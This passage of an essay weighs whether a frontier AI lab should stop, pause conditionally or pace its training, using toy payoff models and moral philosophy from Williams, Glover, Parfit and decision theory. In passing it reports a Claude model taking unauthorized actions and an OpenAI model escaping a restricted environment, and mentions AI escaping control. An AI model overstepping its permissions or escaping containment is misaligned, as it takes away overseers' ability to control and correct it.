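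Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete pacing system would have to make up for them. He also noted that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

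DeepSeek's R1-Zero became much better at mathematics through reinforcement learning, but a limit on pretraining loss would apply to the model in the same way before and after that improvement. Such a limit is also subject to the Lucas critique, because perplexity may track capability well now but less well once the limit gives labs a reason to improve their models in other ways.

### Who would respond, and how

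The next table lists how people expect each group to respond. "Evidence" means others have already responded this way to the same kind of choice. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from a similar choice or has another plausible explanation, and "assertion" means there is only a prediction.

| | Full stop | Conditional pause | Pacing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Carry on and take the lead (assertion) | Some join, or the lab resumes (assertion) | Match cheap steps (evidence) and costly ones (assertion) | Release competing models within weeks (evidence) |
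| Governments | Take the danger more seriously (assertion) | Use the time to negotiate (assertion) | Recommend stricter rules but reject a slowdown (indirect) | React to accidents (evidence) |
| Staff | Many leave for rivals (indirect) | Move to alignment and products (assertion) | Some move to safety work (indirect) | A few resign and speak out (evidence) |
| Public | Becomes more worried (assertion) | Becomes more worried, but may see a false alarm if training resumes (assertion) | Supports slowing down (indirect) | Becomes more worried after accidents (indirect) |

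Kaplan's article is the clearest evidence that labs match a rival's easy steps, because he says he is sharing Anthropic's figures in response to OpenAI's. But publishing a graph is much easier than delaying a model, and nobody has shown that a rival delayed a model because Anthropic did.

The evidence that staff would leave if a lab stopped entirely comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They were defending their chief executive, so the episode shows how easily staff could move but not how many would want to leave over a pause.

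Labs have already paused some training, but these cases don't fill the first two columns. In August, Deutscher's *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) reported one case. Two weeks later, Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported another. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models in September after one escaped a restricted environment.

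In each case the lab was dealing with a problem of its own and wasn't asking anyone else to pause. Both companies were still releasing new models that autumn. So a lab can survive a short, partial pause, but we can't infer how rivals would respond to a long one, or to one announced as an invitation for them to join.

### How likely would others have to be to follow?

We can still ask how confident a lab would need to be that others would follow. Let p be the probability that they do, G the gain if they do, and L the loss if they don't, both compared with no change. On average, the choice changes the outcome by

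p × G − (1 − p) × L,

which is zero when

p = L/(G + L).

In this invented example, the world's value is 50 if the lab changes nothing. If everyone pauses, its value rises to 70. If the lab stops for good and nobody follows, it falls to 40. If the lab pauses for four months, finds that nobody has followed and resumes, it falls only to 48. Pacing has smaller effects either way.

| The lab's choice | Value if others follow | Value if nobody follows | Break-even p | Average when p is 10% | Average when p is 30% |
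|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 70 | 40 | 33% | 43 | 49 |
| Conditional pause | 70 | 48 | 9% | 50.2 | 54.6 |
| Pacing | 54 | 49.5 | 11% | 49.95 | 50.85 |

With these numbers, a lab that thinks others are 30% likely to follow should pause conditionally but not stop for good. The conditional pause is better than the full stop at any given probability below 100% that others follow, because the lab loses less if they don't.

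However, p may depend on what the lab does. Rivals who know that the lab will resume in four months might wait. If that reduced their chance of joining to 10%, a full stop with more than a 34% chance of getting them to join would be the better choice. Rivals would give up less by matching pacing, so they may be more likely to do it. If they had a 50% chance of matching it, pacing would be worth 51.75 on average, and the conditional pause would be better only if p were more than 17%.

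The length of the pause matters too. If the loss is half a point for each month alone, a year-long pause loses 6 points when nobody joins, and the break-even probability rises from 9% to 23%. But a longer pause gives others more time to join, so the best length depends on how quickly they could decide.

Much of the dispute is about G and L. Decker thinks L is large because the lead is valuable, while Irving's plan is designed to make L small. If Mowshowitz is right that a reasonable step may help even when the race goes on, L could be negative, in which case the lab should take that step even if it is sure nobody will follow. If wolajacy is right that a general pause would end in a lasting collapse, G could be negative, and a better chance that others would join would then be a reason not to pause.

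It is also unclear who else would have to stop. If the gain requires four rivals to join, and each has an independent 70% chance of joining, the chance that all four join is only about 24%. But their decisions would be linked, since each would find it easier to pause if the others had. Irving told Reed that fewer than ten people, mostly heads of labs and countries, could probably slow AI down if they agreed to.

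He also said that the heads of the labs want only steps they can take together. OpenAI has said it is open to slowing down alongside others, which makes it more likely to join a pause than a company that has ruled one out. But OpenAI has not said what it would do if Anthropic stopped first, and a company that wants a joint slowdown might still take the lead from a rival that stopped alone.

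## Whether it matters that someone else would have done it

Suppose a lab knew for certain that a less careful rival would take its place if it stopped. It would still have to decide whether that was a good enough reason to carry on. In *Utilitarianism*, Smart and Williams (1973) took opposite sides on whether only consequences matter, and Williams's half contains a well-known example.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man says that the laboratory will carry on whatever George does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will probably push the research along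 faster.

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, examined the excuse "If I don't do it, someone else will", one of several arguments that a single person's act is too insignificant to matter. He expected most people not to take it very seriously in actual cases, but he thought that anyone who judges decisions wholly or mainly by the difference they make would find it very hard to answer.

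### Consequences, integrity and complicity

A consequentialist judges acts only by their results. Suppose George would need six years to develop a weapon that the other, keener chemist would finish in four. By taking the job, George delays the weapon by two years and feeds his family, so on this view he should take it. As Williams points out, consequentialists hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, so George has to take the other chemist's zeal into account.

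A consequentialist also has to count indirect effects. Glover thought that people who act independently on moral questions make it easier for others to resist social pressure. He also described "spirals", in which an act that seems to make no difference turns out to make some, according to Pomona College's philosophy course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). Williams doubted that George would set much of a precedent, because his role isn't public enough. A frontier lab's role is public, so its refusal might do some good even if a rival replaced it completely.

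Williams thinks George should refuse. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing these weapons may be one of George's. A utilitarian would tell him to set that commitment aside because another man's plans happen to make taking the job the better choice. Williams says this would cut George off from the convictions he acts from, and calls it an attack on his integrity. A utilitarian could include George's bad feelings in the calculation, so Williams doesn't base his objection on them.

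Williams doesn't think integrity should always decide what to do. In another of his cases, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He suggests it may matter whether the people at risk are present or hypothetical. A lab that fears human extinction resembles Jim in how much is at stake, but it resembles George in that the victims are in the future. It also has only a forecast of what its rival will do, whereas Jim has the captain's word.

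What integrity requires also depends on a person's commitments. An engineer who joined a lab to make AI safe might feel that leaving would betray that commitment. Mowshowitz's argument depends less on personal convictions. He calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning wrong in itself, and says that anyone helping to build it needs a very good reason not to stop.

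This is close to an argument from complicity, that it's wrong to take part in a wrong even if it would happen without you. On that view, a chemist who didn't object to chemical weapons should refuse George's job too. But it's hard to say who takes part. A person who trains a dangerous model clearly does, but it's less clear whether an outside evaluator does, or a researcher who works only on the model's safeguards.

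### Harm that would have come anyway

Suppose a criminal uses lab A's new model to shut down a hospital's computers. If A hadn't released it, lab B would have released an equally capable one that day, and the criminal would have used that instead. Philosophers call this preemption because A's release took the place of B's. On the simplest comparative account, an act harms people only if they would have been better off without it. By that standard, A harmed nobody, and neither did B, which released nothing.

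Parfit (1984) defends a comparative account in *Reasons and Persons*, and it works well for some decisions. If I can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and someone else will certainly save the life, I should save the arm. Similarly, a lab has a reason to choose a safety problem that others are neglecting.

The account seems to go wrong when several people do harm. In one of Parfit's cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. In another, X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that kills painfully within minutes, and Y kills the victim painlessly before the poison takes effect. Given what the other does, neither X nor Y makes the victim worse off, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

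Parfit replies that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He holds responsible the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He specifies the smallest group because a larger one could include people who had nothing to do with the harm. On this view, if two labs release models that criminals use to attack the same hospital, and either model would have been enough, neither lab can excuse itself by saying the attack would have happened without its model.

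But this doesn't settle the case in which B releases nothing, because Parfit's group consists of people who acted, and B only would have acted. B must already have built its model, so we could count its preparations as part of what the labs did together. That would be harder for a company that had only said it might enter the market. Parfit's reply is therefore more useful when several labs are already building dangerous systems than when one lab is building them and a possible replacement is waiting, as in George's case.

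Sometimes "it makes no difference" means only that the difference is too small to notice. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes just one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover would hold each bandit responsible for a share of the harm equal to one lunch, just as before. A lab that adds a tiny risk for each of a billion people could be in the bandits' position.

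Parfit later changed his mind about joint action. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, concludes that we never need to appeal to it. Parfit distinguished what would be right if a person knew all the facts from what is right given the evidence, and connected blame with the evidence. If two gunmen don't know about each other, each has reason to think his shot will kill, so each is as much to blame as a successful murderer.

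Parfit asks how the gunmen came to be in a position where each knows that the other will shoot. If they agreed to shoot, each was wrong to agree, because his agreement made the other more likely to shoot. If they made no agreement, and there is any chance that the other will hold fire, each should hold fire as long as doing so can't make things worse.

On this view, a lab that recklessly releases a model is still to blame if it later discovers that a rival would have done the same. It has a better excuse if it had strong evidence of this before the release, but the excuse is weaker if its own racing helped make the rival reckless. Labs usually give something up by holding back, so they have to weigh the risk of stopping alone against the chance that others will follow.

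### Should a lab rely on itself to stop later?

A lab may also have to predict its own behaviour. According to CA23, Anthropic's actions reveal a strategy of racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. Scott Alexander's Plan C includes a similar pause. Someone who expects the lab to fail to pause might think it shouldn't race.

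Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, discuss a case with this structure. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never finish, although he could. This would be worse than if he declined and someone else wrote it.

Actualists say he should decline because of what he would actually do if he accepted, while possibilists say he should accept because he could both accept and write the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives a version about an ex-partner's wedding. The guest's best option is to go and be pleasant, but if the guest goes, they will choose to get drunk and ruin the wedding.

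A possibilist tells Procrastinate to do something that will predictably turn out badly, while an actualist seems to excuse him from a duty because he is lazy. Jackson and Pargetter can soften the actualist's problem because, as *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains, they separate how to evaluate options from which options to compare. If the question is only whether he should accept, the answer is no, but if it's whether he should accept *and write*, the answer is yes, because that is better than anything else he could do. Similarly, an actualist could say that a lab ought not to race, but that it ought to race and then pause.

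Both views treat it as settled what the person would do. *Probabilism* proposes a third view, on which the future is open. For a lab, it's natural to use probabilities anyway. In this invented example, racing and then pausing is worth 70, stopping now is worth 45, and racing without pausing is worth 20. If the chance that the lab would pause is q, racing is worth, on average,

70q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 50q.

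This is more than 45 only if q is above 50%. A possibilist would tell the lab to race even if q were 5%, because the lab could still pause.

Vitalik Buterin doubts that safety commitments would survive intense competition, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause supports his view. The company's six-week training delay is only weak evidence against it, because a pause at the critical moment would require a much larger sacrifice. A lab that expects its rivals to give in to commercial pressure needs a reason to think it won't give in too.

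The lab's leaders can raise q by giving someone else the power to stop the lab, preferably someone who wouldn't profit if it continued. Procrastinate could likewise accept on condition that the editor may replace him after a month. An actualist can recommend these arrangements because they change what would happen. Engineers deciding whether to join the lab usually can't make such arrangements, so they should go by what its leaders are likely to do, even if they think the leaders *ought* to pause.

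### When labs reason alike

If two labs have similar information and worries, they might reach the same decision for the same reasons, even if neither can see what the other is doing. One lab's choice would then be evidence about the other's. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is a reason to hold back.

These invented numbers show how much one lab values each outcome. The other lab faces the same choice with the roles reversed.

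| | The other lab holds back | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab holds back | 60 | 10 |
| This lab races | 70 | 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab gets 10 more by racing, whatever the other does. But each gets only 20 if both race, compared with 60 if neither does.

Let k be the probability that the labs think so alike that they will make the same choice. Otherwise, the other lab decides independently and is equally likely to hold back or race. If this lab holds back, it can expect 60k + 35(1 − k). If it races, it can expect 20k + 45(1 − k).

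| k | Average given that this lab holds back | Average given that it races |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 45 |
| 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 32.5 |
| 100% | 60 | 20 |

Evidential decision theorists recommend the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so they would hold back if k is more than 20%. This threshold doesn't depend on how likely an independent rival is to hold back, because racing against an independent rival gains 10 whether or not that rival holds back.

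Causal decision theorists recommend racing, even if k is 100%. This lab's choice doesn't affect the other lab's, so this lab should take the extra 10. They accept that holding back would be a good sign about what the other lab will do, but deny that this is a reason to hold back. Similarly, people who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't, but cancelling an appointment doesn't make anyone healthier. Evidential decision theorists can reply that someone who already knows their symptoms learns nothing more about their health from cancelling. They can also reply that two very similar labs that both reason causally end up with 20 each instead of 60.

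Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory in 2017. Its followers treat a decision as the output of a procedure, and ask what would happen if that output were different wherever anyone uses the procedure. If both labs use the same procedure, this lab should hold back, because its output also determines what the other lab does.

This theory also distinguishes between sources of correlation. Suppose k is 30%, with 10 points from shared reasoning and 20 from shared circumstances, such as both labs being short of chips. An evidential theorist counts all 30 points and concludes that the lab should hold back. A functional theorist counts only the 10, which makes holding back worse by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, so the lab should race. It would be a kind of backtracking for the lab to infer from holding back that chips must be scarce, and that the rival must therefore be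 holding back too.

Real labs may not be alike enough for this to matter. They have different leaders, investors and positions in the race, and committees make many of their decisions. They can also watch each other, and if a rival slows down because it saw a lab pause, a causal theorist would also count that as an effect of the pause. Irving's doubt about companies acting on ambiguous evidence also applies here, since "they probably think as we do" is more ambiguous than most evidence. If only one lab takes this argument seriously, its decision is poor evidence about labs that have never considered it. Even if the labs are similar, they might all decide to race.

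Labs that cared only about how AI turns out for everybody might not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they both value the outcome at 60 if both hold back, 20 if both race, and 10 if only one races. Parfit discusses a case like this, which he takes from Donald Regan, and thinks each person should predict that the other will aim for the best outcome. With these numbers, a lab should hold back if it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the other will, and causal theorists can agree. Both labs could still end up racing if, as Parfit says of his own case, "some credible joker" had told each that the other would choose the worse option.

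### Buterin's objection and the argument over analogies

In his November 2026 essay, Vitalik Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds that don't require labs to think alike. He says people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he finds in the Golden Rule, Kant and Alexander's earlier essays. Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", which works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because any lab can race if it believes it is the good one.

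If several labs followed Plan C, they could end up racing each other. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports Buterin's concern that each lab might treat the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, while all claimed to be protecting the public. He also expects the pressure to stay ahead to reward secrecy and lead each lab to trust fewer people.

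In his half of *Utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart objects to arguments that compare everyone following a rule with nobody following it, because often some people will follow it and others won't. He calls it "rule worship" to keep a generally good rule when breaking it would do more good. Alexander could similarly reply that a lab has to choose what to do given the rivals it actually has. But Buterin's argument is partly a forecast about those rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic both present themselves as careful developers, so a race between labs that each think they should win can happen without everyone adopting Plan C.

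The result also depends on the rule we imagine everyone following. "Race if you think you're safer than the others" works badly if every lab believes it's the safest. "Race only while others are racing" does better, because once everyone has stopped, nobody has a reason to start again. But if everyone is already racing, they could all carry on, each waiting for the others to stop.

In the reply that Pace quotes, Alexander says he favours win-win bargains but doesn't think the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and he wouldn't ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it so as not to leave it to bad people. He admits none of these analogies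 is perfect.

Pace offers other examples. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction, one of them to stop the other. In both cases, Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the first group should reward the second or punish it too. In a third, a company that works on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and the company's own staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

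Alexander's examples of war and disarmament leave out an important danger. Ukraine's weapons mainly endanger its enemy, but an AI that escapes control could kill everyone, including the people who built it. Pace's nuclear example includes this danger, but in that example a government has already stopped the first threat and can choose what to do about the second. No government has stopped the leading AI labs. If the cartels were about to win and nobody else could stop them, some people who would otherwise condemn the citizens' militia might support it.

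Pace's doomsday company is the hardest of his analogies for Alexander to answer because it doesn't depend on a government. Alexander could say an employee should stay if the company would make the device much less likely to go off, or would build it first and never use it. Being "slightly smarter about safety" might not be enough, especially if a second device doubled the chances of an accident. An employee who thinks it's wrong to build such a device at all would have a reason to quit even if staying reduced the danger.
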